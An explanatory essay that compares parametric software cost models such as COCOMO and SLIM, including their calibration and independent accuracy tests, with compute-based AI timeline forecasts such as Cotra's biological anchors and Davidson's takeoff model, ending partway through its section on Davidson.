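# What parametric software cost models teach about compute-based AI timeline models

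## What do the two kinds of model calculate?

A parametric cost model is a formula that predicts how much work a software project will take. The user enters the expected size of the program, rates the project on attributes such as required reliability and staff skill, and gets an estimate of the effort in person-months (a person-month is one person working for one month). The constants in the formula come from past projects and expert opinion. Such models grew out of American defence and aerospace work in the 1960s and 1970s, when large computer systems kept overrunning their budgets. The best known is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 and revised in the 1990s as COCOMO II.

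A compute-based timeline model predicts when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a chosen milestone. Its builders estimate how much computation a developer would need to train a system that reaches the milestone, and when that much will be available. They count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. The landmark example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020). "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

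In a review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that AI timeline models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. They want these models to face the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models get. Software cost models have been tested against real projects for decades, and their formula looks a good deal like the timeline formula, so their record is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust a timeline.

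No published work seems to have compared the two kinds of model. The closest is *ACEM* (2026), which reviews cost models since the 1970s as background to a new model of the cost of AI coding agents' work. It does not cover when AI will reach a given capability. The matching of parts below is therefore a new proposal that no literature yet supports.

### The cost formula

Boehm and Valerdi (2008), in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, give the general form of COCOMO. In slightly different symbols it reads:

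effort = a × KSLOC^b × (product of the effort multipliers)

KSLOC is the program's size in thousands of source lines of code. The constant a sets the overall level of effort, and the exponent b sets how fast effort grows with size. Each effort multiplier, read from a table, raises or lowers the estimate to account for one attribute of the project.

Both a and b depend on which of COCOMO's three "modes" a project falls into. Boehm's article *Software Engineering Economics* describes organic mode as stable, familiar and forgiving work. Embedded mode covers ambitious software under tight constraints, such as avionics, and uses an a of 2.8 and a b of 1.20.

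For an embedded project of 100 KSLOC, the estimate is 2.8 × 100^1.20, or about 703 person-months, which is close to sixty people working for a year. Because b is above 1, large programs take more effort per line than small ones. The estimate for a 10-KSLOC embedded project is 44 person-months, or 4.4 per thousand lines, compared with 7.0 for the larger project.

COCOMO then applies its fifteen multipliers, each of which is 1.00 for an average rating. Suppose the project needs high reliability (1.15) and the software is very complex (1.30), but the firm has good analysts (0.86) and everything else is average. Together these multiply to about 1.29, so the estimate rises from 703 to 904 person-months.

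COCOMO multiplies its factors because adding them can give odd results. The System Development Corporation built a model for the US Air Force in 1965 that added its factors. As Boehm points out, it added 7 person-months for a switch to assembly language whatever the size of the program, and it estimated minus 33 person-months for a project rated zero on every factor. In COCOMO, very high complexity adds 30%, which is 13 person-months on the small project above and 211 on the large one. Boehm and Valerdi's rule is that a factor with a local effect, such as one more line of code, should be added. A factor that affects the whole system should be multiplied, and one that has a proportionally larger effect on large projects than on small ones belongs in the exponent.

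### The timeline formula

The timeline formula also uses effective compute, which is the compute of a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If a developer trains a system with 10^26 FLOP and algorithms now need a tenth of the compute they needed in the base year, the run counts as 10^27 effective FLOP.

Write C for the effective compute of the largest run today, R for the amount that the milestone requires, and g for the factor by which effective compute grows each year. After t years the largest run has C × g^t. The milestone arrives when that equals R, and solving for t gives:

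years to the milestone = log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls this step "simple division", which is about right, provided one divides the logarithms.

For illustration only, let C be 10^27 and R be 10^33, a gap of six orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, closing the gap takes 6 ÷ 0.398, or about 15 years. If it grows 12-fold a year, closing the gap takes 6 ÷ 1.079, or a little under 6 years.

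The two growth rates have some basis in data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that spending on AI hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The slow case is thus a world in which spending keeps rising but chips and algorithms don't improve. The report also estimates that the compute of the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 4 a year and that algorithms add a factor of 3, which multiply to 12. Its own total for effective compute is 11.25, rounded down to 10 out of caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows 5-fold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves between 2-fold and 6-fold. Those figures multiply to between 10 and 30, and would close the same gap in four to six years.

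In practice, modellers rarely believe in a single value of R, so they spread their probability over many values and report a range of dates. The division also works in one step only while g stays constant. If spending levels off, or AI begins to speed up AI research, the modeller has to add up the growth year by year.

### Matching the parts

Logarithms turn products into sums, and they bring out the likeness. For the cost model:

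log(effort) = log(a) + b × log(KSLOC) + log(EM1) + log(EM2) + …

In base-10 logarithms, the worked case is the sum 0.447 + 2.400 + 0.061 + 0.114 − 0.066 = 2.956, and 10^2.956 is again 904. Each attribute contributes one term, which does not depend on the others.

The timeline model contains the same sort of sum. Yearly growth is the product of a hardware factor, a spending factor and an algorithmic factor, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. With the figures of Genewein and colleagues (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending, 3 for algorithms), that sum is 0.176 + 0.398 + 0.477 = 1.051. The numerator of the fraction is the difference log(R) − log(C). When that difference is 6, dividing it by 1.051 gives 5.7 years.

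| Role in the formula | Cost model | Timeline model |
|---|---|---|
| How big the job is | KSLOC | required compute, R |
| What makes it easier or harder | effort multipliers | yearly factors for algorithms, spending and hardware |
| Starting level | the constant a | current effective compute, C |
| Result | person-months | years |

The third row is the loosest comparison, because researchers estimate C from actual training runs, whereas a is a fitted constant with no meaning of its own.

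The formula for R is a closer match. For most of her anchors (quantities she uses to estimate the requirement, such as the computation of the human brain), Cotra calculates the requirement as F × H × K × P^α. F is the computation the system performs per second of human-speed thought. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. K is a constant, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a neural network), and α is an exponent. The formula has almost the same terms as COCOMO, which multiplies a constant by a size raised to a power and by some multipliers.

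The two size terms also share a weakness. Nobody knows the size of a program when the project starts. Boehm calls sizing the biggest difficulty in using the models and reports two experiments in which several teams wrote a program to the same specification. The longest version had five times as many instructions as the shortest in one experiment and three times as many in the other. With an exponent of 1.20, a fivefold difference in size becomes a sevenfold difference in estimated effort.

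The same is true of required compute today, to a much greater degree. In a summary of Cotra's report, the research group Epoch AI gives a median requirement for each anchor, and these medians span thirteen orders of magnitude. The lowest is about 10^28 FLOP, based on the computation one human brain performs while growing up. The highest is about 10^41 FLOP, based on all the computation animal nervous systems performed over evolution.

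The two guesses also improve at different speeds. Boehm puts early cost estimates within a factor of four either way, then a factor of two once the team has settled on a concept, then 1.5 once it has written down the requirements. When the program is finished, anyone can count its lines. If developers train a system with 10^27 effective FLOP and do not reach the milestone, that counts against every value of R below 10^27 but does very little to distinguish 10^30 from 10^35.

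### Where the match breaks down

An input error affects the two models' results differently. In the cost model, an error in the size changes the effort by a similar factor. For example, doubling the size of an embedded project multiplies the effort by 2.3. In the timeline model, an error in R by some factor only adds or subtracts years. If the true requirement is ten times the estimate, the milestone comes 2.5 years later when effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and 11 months later when it grows 12-fold. A timeline model can therefore give a usable date even when R is very uncertain.

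A mistake about growth, by contrast, stretches or shrinks the whole wait. Moving from 2.5-fold to 12-fold growth brought the illustrative date forward by nine and a half years. With growth held at 12-fold, the requirement R would have to fall by more than ten orders of magnitude to produce the same shift. Growth is also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, but its estimates range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. With 4-fold growth in training compute, that range means the gap of six orders of magnitude could take anywhere from under three years to ten years to close.

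Both forms also treat their factors as independent, but there is evidence in both fields that they are not. Boehm and Valerdi report that some software firms found their most complex projects had the highest productivity, because they gave those projects their best people. A table that raises the estimate by 30% for complexity and lowers it by 14% for good analysts accounts for this only if the user rates both honestly.

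For AI, the problem is that algorithmic progress may depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reconstructs the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 and traces 88% of them, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Suppose growth in training compute fell from 4-fold to 2-fold a year. The product form would keep the algorithmic factor at 3 and close the gap of six orders of magnitude in just under eight years. If the algorithmic factor also fell to 2, closing the gap would take ten years. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth built on effective compute, lists among its limitations that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses how gains vary with scale.

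The two kinds of model differ most seriously in their evidence. Boehm had 63 finished projects of known size and cost, so he could see how far his formula missed on each one. A timeline model predicts a single event that has not happened. With no past transformative AIs to supply compute figures, no one can fit R the way Boehm fitted a and b. Sarma and colleagues list among the field's gaps a lack of resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose outcomes can now be checked.

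### Measuring the error

Four terms from the cost-model literature come up constantly, and invented numbers are enough to explain them.

Calibration means setting the constants of a formula from data. Suppose a firm has three finished embedded projects. The standard formula gives 100, 200 and 400 person-months for them, and they really took 130, 250 and 540. Actual effort ran at 1.30, 1.25 and 1.35 times the estimate, so the firm multiplies a by 1.30, from 2.8 to 3.64. (Forecasters use the same word for something else. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance do happen.)

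The adjusted formula now misses those three projects by less than 3% on average. This is no great achievement, because the same three projects set the constant. An out-of-sample test compares predictions with cases that played no part in setting the constants. Researchers usually simulate one by "holding out" some of their finished projects, as Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation*, explain, since what a manager cares about is the next project. Say the firm goes on to complete four more:

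| Project | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 100 | 10% |
| B | 240 | 200 | 20% |
| C | 300 | 500 | 40% |
| D | 600 | 400 | 50% |

The relative error is the absolute difference between the estimate and the actual value, divided by the actual value. Its average over all the projects is the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE). Here the MMRE is (10 + 20 + 40 + 50) ÷ 4 = 30%, ten times what we would expect from the fit to the first three projects. The MMRE is the usual measure of accuracy, though Shepperd and MacDonell consider it biased in favour of models that underestimate.

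*Dataset Quality Assessment* (2017) defines PRED(25) as the share of predictions within 25% of the actual value. Two of the four predictions, those for projects A and B, are that close, so PRED(25) is 50%. A good model has a low MMRE and a high PRED(25).

Neither measure is much use for judging a forecast of a single date. If a model puts the milestone 15 years away and it arrives in 6, the relative error is 150%, but no one can calculate that until the milestone arrives. With only one case, PRED(25) can only be 0 or 100%. The growth factor is easier to check, because researchers can estimate it every year. If a model assumed 2.5-fold growth and effective compute grew 12-fold, the relative error is 79%, and researchers could calculate it years before the milestone arrived.

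## How were the software models fitted, and how accurate were they on new projects?

### Building COCOMO

In 1976 Robert Walquist, a division manager at the American aerospace and defence company TRW, told Boehm that he had spent three weeks signing proposals with software budgets of over $50 million. The best experts on each proposal team had agreed on the figure, but nobody could explain why it was $50 million rather than $30 million or $100 million. Walquist wanted something better, and gave Boehm access to the company's experts and cost data. This account comes from *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016), which Boehm co-wrote.

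TRW already had a cost model, built by Ray Wolverton. As Boehm describes it, the user split the program into components and read each component's cost per instruction off curves, based on its type, novelty and difficulty. For a new 1,000-instruction data-management module of medium difficulty, the model estimated $46 an instruction, or $46,000. The curves suited one class of government command-and-control projects but were less accurate for some of TRW's other work, which included embedded, engineering and scientific software.

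Boehm, Wolverton and Kurt Fischer held meetings and exercises in which experts judged how much each project attribute mattered. They combined these judgments with TRW's data and earlier models to build the Software Cost Estimation Program. For 20 projects with solid data, its estimates were within 30% of actual effort in all but one case, and mostly within 15%. This was probably not an out-of-sample test, since the team had used TRW's data to build the program.

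Boehm then gathered more projects, some from TRW and about 35 through the courses he taught at universities and to industry, which gave him the 63 he could publish. Kelly (1993) describes the steps in more detail in *A Methodology for Software Cost Estimation Using Machine Learning Techniques*, though he wrongly says all 63 projects came from TRW. Boehm first reviewed existing models and ran a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. He calibrated the resulting formula on 12 finished projects, but when the database grew to 56, the formula no longer explained the differences between projects reasonably well.

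COCOMO failed its first test on new projects, which Boehm ran himself. To fix the model, he sorted the same 56 projects into three modes and fitted separate constants for each. He added the last seven projects later.

| Mode | Typical work | a | b | Estimate for 100 KSLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | small, familiar systems with flexible specifications | 3.2 | 1.05 | 403 person-months |
| Semidetached | a mixture, such as most transaction processing | 3.0 | 1.12 | 521 person-months |
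| Embedded | strict specifications tied to hardware or regulations | 2.8 | 1.20 | 703 person-months |

The fifteen effort multipliers cover the product, the computer it runs on, the staff and the way the project is run. The multiplier is 1.46 for the weakest analysts and 0.71 for the strongest, so the weakest need about twice as much effort for the same program. The multipliers for programmers have almost the same range.

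The multiplier tables contain more than fifty values other than 1.00, but the database has only sixty-three projects. That is too few to estimate all those values by statistics alone, so judgement had to supply many of them. Kelly notes that Boehm did not rely heavily on statistical analysis because he thought software development was too complex for it.

Intermediate COCOMO, the version with multipliers, estimated effort to within 20% of the actual figure for about 68% of the 63 projects. Boehm compares it with Basic COCOMO, which uses only size and mode, in *Software Development Effort Estimation*, a published debate between Jørgensen and Boehm. Basic COCOMO's estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of actual effort for 29% of the projects (about 18), compared with 78% (about 49) for Intermediate COCOMO.

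These figures measure fit, since the constants were set partly from the same projects. Boehm doubted that any model could do much better while firms kept such loose records. A project's reported effort could change by more than 20%, and often by a factor of two, depending on whether a person-month included training, secretaries or unpaid overtime.

### How SLIM got its constants

SLIM, a commercial model from the late 1970s, has far fewer constants. Larry Putnam built it on the observation that staffing on a large project rises and then tails off along what statisticians call a Rayleigh curve. His main equation is:

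size = C × effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3)

Size is measured in lines of code, effort in person-years over the software's whole life, and time in years of development. C is a "technology constant" that stands for everything else. Boehm gives its usual range as 610 to 57,314. A firm could calculate C from its own past projects, or use the program to estimate it from answers about programming practices, hardware limits and staff experience.

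Effort varies inversely with the cube of C, so setting C 20% too low almost doubles the estimated effort if size and time stay the same. Time has an even larger exponent, so according to the equation, a manager can halve the cost of a project by allowing 19% more time. Boehm calls this tradeoff the most controversial part of the model.

### Kemerer's test

Chris Kemerer of Carnegie Mellon University ran the best-known independent test of these models. He reported the main results in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (1986) and published the full paper in 1987. He used data on 15 finished projects from a national consulting firm that built data-processing systems for businesses and non-profit organisations. The programs averaged about 200,000 lines, and most were written in COBOL, a language for business software.

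Kemerer compared COCOMO and SLIM with two models that do not need a count of lines. One was ESTIMACS, a commercial product by Howard Rubin. The other was Function Points, which Allan Albrecht had devised at IBM and which measures a program by what it does for its users. *A Comparative Study of the Reliability of Function Point Analysis* (Gurner, 1991) gives the average weights: 4 points for each type of input or inquiry, 5 for each output, 10 for each internal file and 7 for each file shared with other programs. Ratings of fourteen general characteristics then raise or lower the total by up to 35%.

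For each model, Kemerer calculated the average relative error. He also fitted a straight line between the estimates and the actual effort, to see how closely one followed the other. The average errors ran from 85% to 772%:

| Model | Average error | How well estimates tracked actual effort |
|---|---|---|
| ESTIMACS | 85% | worst |
| Function Points | just over 100% | third |
| COCOMO | around 600% | second |
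| SLIM | 772% | best (88% of the variation) |

The two orders are exact opposites, which is possible because a model with a large average error can still get the relative sizes of projects right. Suppose three projects took 50, 100 and 200 person-months. If a model estimates 400, 800 and 1,600, its average error is 700%, but dividing its estimates by eight would make them perfect. If another model estimates 100 every time, its average error is only 50%, but a manager can't use it to tell which project is the biggest.

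An estimate that is too low can have a relative error of at most 100%, because the lowest possible estimate is zero, so averages of 600% and 772% can only come from estimates that were several times too high. COCOMO and SLIM distinguished large projects from small ones fairly well, but their estimates of how much work each project took were very poor.

Kemerer's test made the models look better than they would in practice. He entered the true number of lines of code, which no manager knows at the start of a project. He also fitted the line to the same 15 projects that he used to judge it, so the 88% is a measure of fit, not of accuracy on new projects. He still concluded that the models did a poor job of capturing what makes programmers productive.

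### What the models' origins explain

Kemerer thought that Function Points and ESTIMACS probably had smaller errors because they came from business data processing, as did his projects. In the published paper, *An empirical validation of software cost estimation models*, he found that the models from other settings needed significant calibration. COCOMO came from a company that built command-and-control systems and embedded software, where specifications are strict and a fault can have serious consequences. Each line of such a program takes more work than a line of a payroll system, so constants that suit these programs will overestimate the work needed for a payroll system.

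Gurner, a US Air Force captain, found something similar with three estimating programs that used function points. He tested them on 36 finished business projects from Albrecht's and Kemerer's data, setting the programs to treat every project as military. All three predicted effort reliably but tended to overestimate it. Gurner suspected that private firms might be more productive than military contractors, but left the question open.

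Menzies and colleagues later tested COCOMO II, with its constants from 2000 unchanged, on 17 NASA projects from the following decade. None of the rival methods they compared ranked above it. These projects were about the most favourable new cases for the model, because they were aerospace projects with data in COCOMO's own format.

Origins can't fully explain Kemerer's result, though. Boehm's 63 projects included business software, and he had created the organic mode partly for such work. In the debate with Jørgensen, he says outsiders also get bad results from COCOMO because they count differently. He and his colleagues once found differences of a factor of three between the data in an evaluation, which he does not name, and data that followed COCOMO's definitions. But even if Kemerer's data had an error of that size, correcting it would have left COCOMO's estimates at more than twice the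 actual effort.

Like SLIM, a timeline model can have growth rates that match the record while its requirement, R, is far too high. Even an overestimate as large as SLIM's would move the date by less than two and a half years at the growth rates used earlier. But Kemerer could measure SLIM's error only because he had finished projects to compare it with, and there are no such results to check R against.

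### Other independent tests

The US Air Force commissioned a broader test a few years before Kemerer's. Thibodeau's *An Evaluation of Software Cost Estimating Models* (1981) tested nine models, including SLIM and Wolverton's but not COCOMO, on 45 projects from three organisations. Its error measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large misses count for more.

On similar projects with similar staff and management, the most accurate models had an average error of about 25%. A model this accurate on one organisation's projects could have an error of nearly 100% on another's. Thibodeau measured these errors after calibrating the models on the test data, and he warned that errors on a new project would be larger. He also found that calibration affected accuracy more than the model's form did. Boehm cautions, however, that the best results generally came from calibrated models on data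 sets with few projects, where a close fit is easiest to get.

*An Assessment and Comparison of Common Software Cost Estimation Modeling Techniques* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1999) summarises another test, which Conte and colleagues ran in the 1980s on six sets of data from very different settings. The average error for SLIM, COCOMO and a model by Randall Jensen was between 70% and 90%. That is far lower than the error of COCOMO and SLIM on Kemerer's projects, which suggests that the firm he studied was an unusually hard case for them, but it is still several times the error that Boehm saw on his own data. Conte's group then built a new model, calibrated it separately to each of the six sets, and reduced the average error to 21%. Because they calibrated and tested the model on the same projects, this result doesn't show how accurate it would be on new ones.

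### Models against experts

Most software firms never adopted formal models and kept asking experienced staff for estimates. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, reviewed 16 studies comparing the two approaches. He classed an estimate as judgement if a person used intuition in the final step to reach a number, and as a model estimate if that step used a formula.

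Experts were more accurate on average in ten of the studies, and models were more accurate in six. This is surprising because formulas usually match or beat experts in most other fields where researchers have compared the two, including medicine and football.

The experts were only slightly more accurate than the models. Across the twelve studies that reported average relative error, the average weighted by number of estimates was 99% for experts and 107% for models. Without one laboratory study that had very large errors, both averages were 78%. Of the six studies of estimates in working organisations, three favoured experts and three favoured models, with no large differences.

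The laboratory study in question, by Vicinanza and colleagues (1991), shows how much depends on which expert one asks. Five experienced professionals, COCOMO and Function Points estimated ten projects from Kemerer's data:

| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 32% |
| Expert 5 | 66% |
| Function Points | 107% |
| Expert 4 | 141% |
| Expert 3 | 146% |
| COCOMO | 758% |
| Expert 1 | 1,107% |

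The most accurate expert had the most experience of similar projects and made his estimates by recalling them. The least accurate had a background in military software, which Jørgensen thinks may explain his errors. If so, his estimates, like COCOMO's, were wrong because they were based on how much work software takes in a different field.

Experts' estimates were much more accurate when they knew more about the project. Their average error was 157% in the four studies where they saw only the data that went into the models, and 36% in the studies where they had more information, such as the client's written requirements or knowledge of the team. Jørgensen warns that some tasks may also have been harder than others.

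Models did better when someone had fitted them to the organisation that used them. Among models with no local calibration, four studies had the experts ahead and one had the model ahead. Among models built from an organisation's own data or from very similar projects, two had the experts ahead and four the model. (One more study of uncalibrated models and three more of locally fitted ones gave mixed results.)

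Formulas also seem to protect somewhat against wishful thinking. In a company that Jørgensen had studied earlier, estimates made with Function Points were off by 10% on average and experts' estimates by 20%, and every error above 30% came from an expert. But when he applied the Function Points method exactly as textbooks prescribe, the average error rose to 58%, probably because the company's staff had been mixing a good deal of their own judgement into the formula.

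The comparisons between models and experts were not entirely fair to either side. In several studies, researchers gave the models the true size of the finished program, while the experts had made their estimates before work began. But the experts had an advantage too, because a team that believes an expert's estimate may work to meet it, while a formula applied years later cannot affect the result.

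Four of the studies tried combining judgement with models. In the earliest, 14 project leaders estimated a project that had taken eight person-months. Their own estimates averaged 28.4, two commercial models gave averages of 27.7 and 48.5, and after seeing the models' estimates the leaders settled on 27.7. Combining did not make their estimate worse, but it could not make it accurate, because every estimate was more than three times the actual effort. Two later studies found that a combination was more accurate than any single method, and in the fourth the experts were slightly more accurate than the combination. Jørgensen concludes that combining gives about the accuracy of the best single method, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which method that will be.

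These findings give less guidance on AI milestones. A formula does best when calibrated to finished cases of the same kind, and Expert 2 did best because he could remember such cases. There are no finished cases of transformative AI, so both formulas and experts lose their main advantage.

### The debate between Jørgensen and Boehm

Jørgensen and Boehm argued the matter out in print after the review. Both favour combining methods, but they agreed to take opposite sides.

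Jørgensen argued that researchers had had more than 40 years, and over a thousand studies and reports, to show that formal models work, and that they should now try to improve expert judgement. Experts had been more accurate than models in ten of the 16 studies, mostly using simple, unstructured methods. Only 15% of the journal papers on effort estimation had examined judgement, so there was probably more room to improve judgement than models.

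He also thought that models had limits which more research would not remove. The relation between size and effort differs between data sets, and it changes within a single firm as people learn and tools improve. The most important fact about a project may also be one that no formula includes. His example is a serious conflict between the project leader and the best programmer. A user could add a rating for such conflicts, but someone would have to judge how much they matter, so the estimate would again depend on judgement.

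Boehm replied that ten out of 16 was not conclusive, because the experts in these studies may not be typical of the people who make estimates at work. He added that if most firms rely on judgement, their record is not encouraging. In surveys by the Standish Group, a research firm, only about 30% of projects delivered their software within the estimates. The analyst Capers Jones found that only four projects out of 50 had estimates within 10% of the actual result. Jørgensen agreed that judgement was far from perfect, but found it all the more surprising, given this, that models had not beaten it.

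Boehm said that COCOMO has multipliers precisely because the relation between size and effort changes. Several critics had lacked the data to use the multipliers and had tested only Basic COCOMO, so their poor results did not surprise him. As evidence, he cited the share of projects estimated within a factor of 1.3, which rose from 29% to 78% with the multipliers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both figures come from the 63 projects on which the model was based. COCOMO's ratings for analysts and programmers are meant to cover how well a team works together, including any quarrels, but Boehm admitted that there is never enough data to calibrate them for exceptional teams.

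Boehm said that even when a model's total is wrong, its estimates of the relative effect of each attribute are generally fairly accurate. He added that a model can work through hundreds of alternatives in the time an expert needs for one. Kemerer's results are broadly consistent with this, since COCOMO and SLIM ranked projects much better than they estimated their costs. But those results don't show that the individual multipliers are right, and Jørgensen had seen no evidence that this sort of analysis helps anyone. Boehm did offer a survey of 44 acquisition managers and cost professionals. On a scale where 3 means that models and judgement are equally valuable, they rated models about 4.3 for preparing cost proposals but only about 2.6 for deciding whether to build or buy software. The respondents came from a workshop and a forum on cost estimation, where models were likely to be popular.

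They disagreed most directly about pressure. Boehm liked that a model's estimate does not fall just because a customer or manager wants a smaller number. To lower it, somebody has to go on record with a smaller program or better ratings. Jørgensen answered that people under pressure choose the ratings too. This could easily happen, since in COCOMO's own table, moving both the analysts and the programmers from "nominal" to "high" cuts the estimate by 26%. Both men have a point, because anyone who checked the ratings would see the change, but only someone who knew the team could say whether it was honest.

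Boehm once thought that if firms kept comparing estimates with results and adjusting their models, the estimates would get closer and closer to perfect. He eventually gave up that hope because the software field "continues to reinvent and rebaseline itself too rapidly". He still advised firms to save their estimates and learn from the misses, but also to plan for the estimate being wrong by building the most valuable features first and dropping the marginal ones if time or money ran short.

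## Where do the numbers in AI timeline models come from?

Timeline modellers have no finished cases to fit their models to, so they start from measurements of how quickly chips and algorithms have improved and budgets have grown. They borrow other numbers from neuroscience, economics and the history of wartime industry. For the rest they rely on judgement, mostly in estimating the requirement, R.

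### Bio Anchors

Cotra started from the human brain's computation, which she estimated at about 10^15 FLOP per second. She raised this to 10^16 for a transformative AI system, based on how sophisticated neural networks seemed in 2020.

Larger networks need more training data, so she also had to estimate the number of parameters. Existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process. She expected a transformative system to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, partly because synapses fire about that often and people speak and read a few words a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which implies 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

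She took the relation between parameters and data (K and α in her formula for R) from a curve fitted to experiments on existing networks. No experiment could give her H, the effective horizon, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so increasing H from a second to a year raises R by seven and a half orders of magnitude.

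Cotra split this range into short, medium and long horizons and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three more hypotheses from biology, based on the computation a brain performs in one lifetime, the size of the human genome in bytes (which she took as a rough parameter count) and the computation performed over the course of evolution. For evolution, she assumed an average population of 10^21 animals over roughly 10^16 seconds, each with the computing power of a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP per second), which gives 10^41 FLOP. She suspected that developers could do better than evolution, but did not lower the number, partly as a "fudge" for things she might have missed.

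| Hypothesis | Median R with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Time for algorithms to halve R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one brain | 10^28 FLOP | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% | 3 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% | 2 years |
| Long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% | 2 years |
| More than evolution | not estimated | 10% | not estimated |

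The weights are entirely her judgement. She gave a 90% chance that the compute of evolution or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be. She gave the 10% difference to the evolution hypothesis. From the 80%, she assigned weights to the hypotheses that needed less compute, then gave the remaining 15% to the long-horizon hypothesis. She could see how someone might choose a third instead of 80%.

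Astral Codex Ten points out that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis would barely change Ajeya Cotra's dates, because the high and low anchors cancel out. They cancel out because she put 35% of the weight on hypotheses below the medium-horizon one and 35% on those above it.

Cotra also took into account that nobody had yet built transformative AI. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 FLOP for around $1 million. If that much compute were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore removed all probability below 10^23 FLOP and some of it between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and 10% under the short-horizon hypothesis.

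### Cotra's growth rates

Cotra had more data for the growth rates, though she adjusted them heavily. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra weighed a slow recent trend against a faster, much longer-running one, and allowed for new technologies such as optical computing. She thought these forecasts were the most likely in her report to be "knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the chip industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert.

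Cotra based her spending forecast on what companies could afford. She assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025. The big AI companies held $50–100 billion in cash and could borrow against market values of nearly $1 trillion, so by 2040 one of them might spend hundreds of billions on a project. She estimated that $100 billion of this could go on the final training run, which means spending would double roughly every two years from 2025. She capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

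Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 system. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers can work on directly. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, which lowered the yearly gain from a factor of about 1.7 to between 1.2 and 1.4.

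As in Kemerer's test of COCOMO, the numbers came from a different kind of work. Cotra recognized this problem and adjusted for it, but Astral Codex Ten argues that she adjusted in the wrong direction and that this input contributed more than any other to her late dates. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

The same formula gives very different dates when other people choose the inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar put their median forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and left R unchanged. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The spending forecasts made the most difference. They implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, compared with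 Cotra's 2.5 years for the whole period. Many of the superforecasters had started from the current cost of a training run and multiplied it by a modest factor.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped build two of the models described below, put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and recalls getting a median of around 2030. So the formula has produced dates sixty years apart, depending on whose judgement set the inputs.

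### Davidson's feedback model

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) adds to Cotra's model the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. His final milestone is AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, which he considered harder than transformative AI. He shifted Cotra's distribution for R up by a factor of ten and cut the chance of needing more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%.

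Davidson also needed the requirement for a weaker system, one that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. He called the difference between the two requirements the effective FLOP gap, and had several rough ways of estimating it:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. He guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude.
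- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", he took a tenfold larger brain to be worth 120 points, which would cross the gap. A tenfold larger network might need 100 times as much training compute, so this suggests two orders of magnitude.
- If 20% of tasks need only short-horizon training and the rest need long-horizon training, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

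In his central case, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36, and the model interpolates between these points. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight possible. None of the evidence comes from observing AI automate a growing share of the economy.

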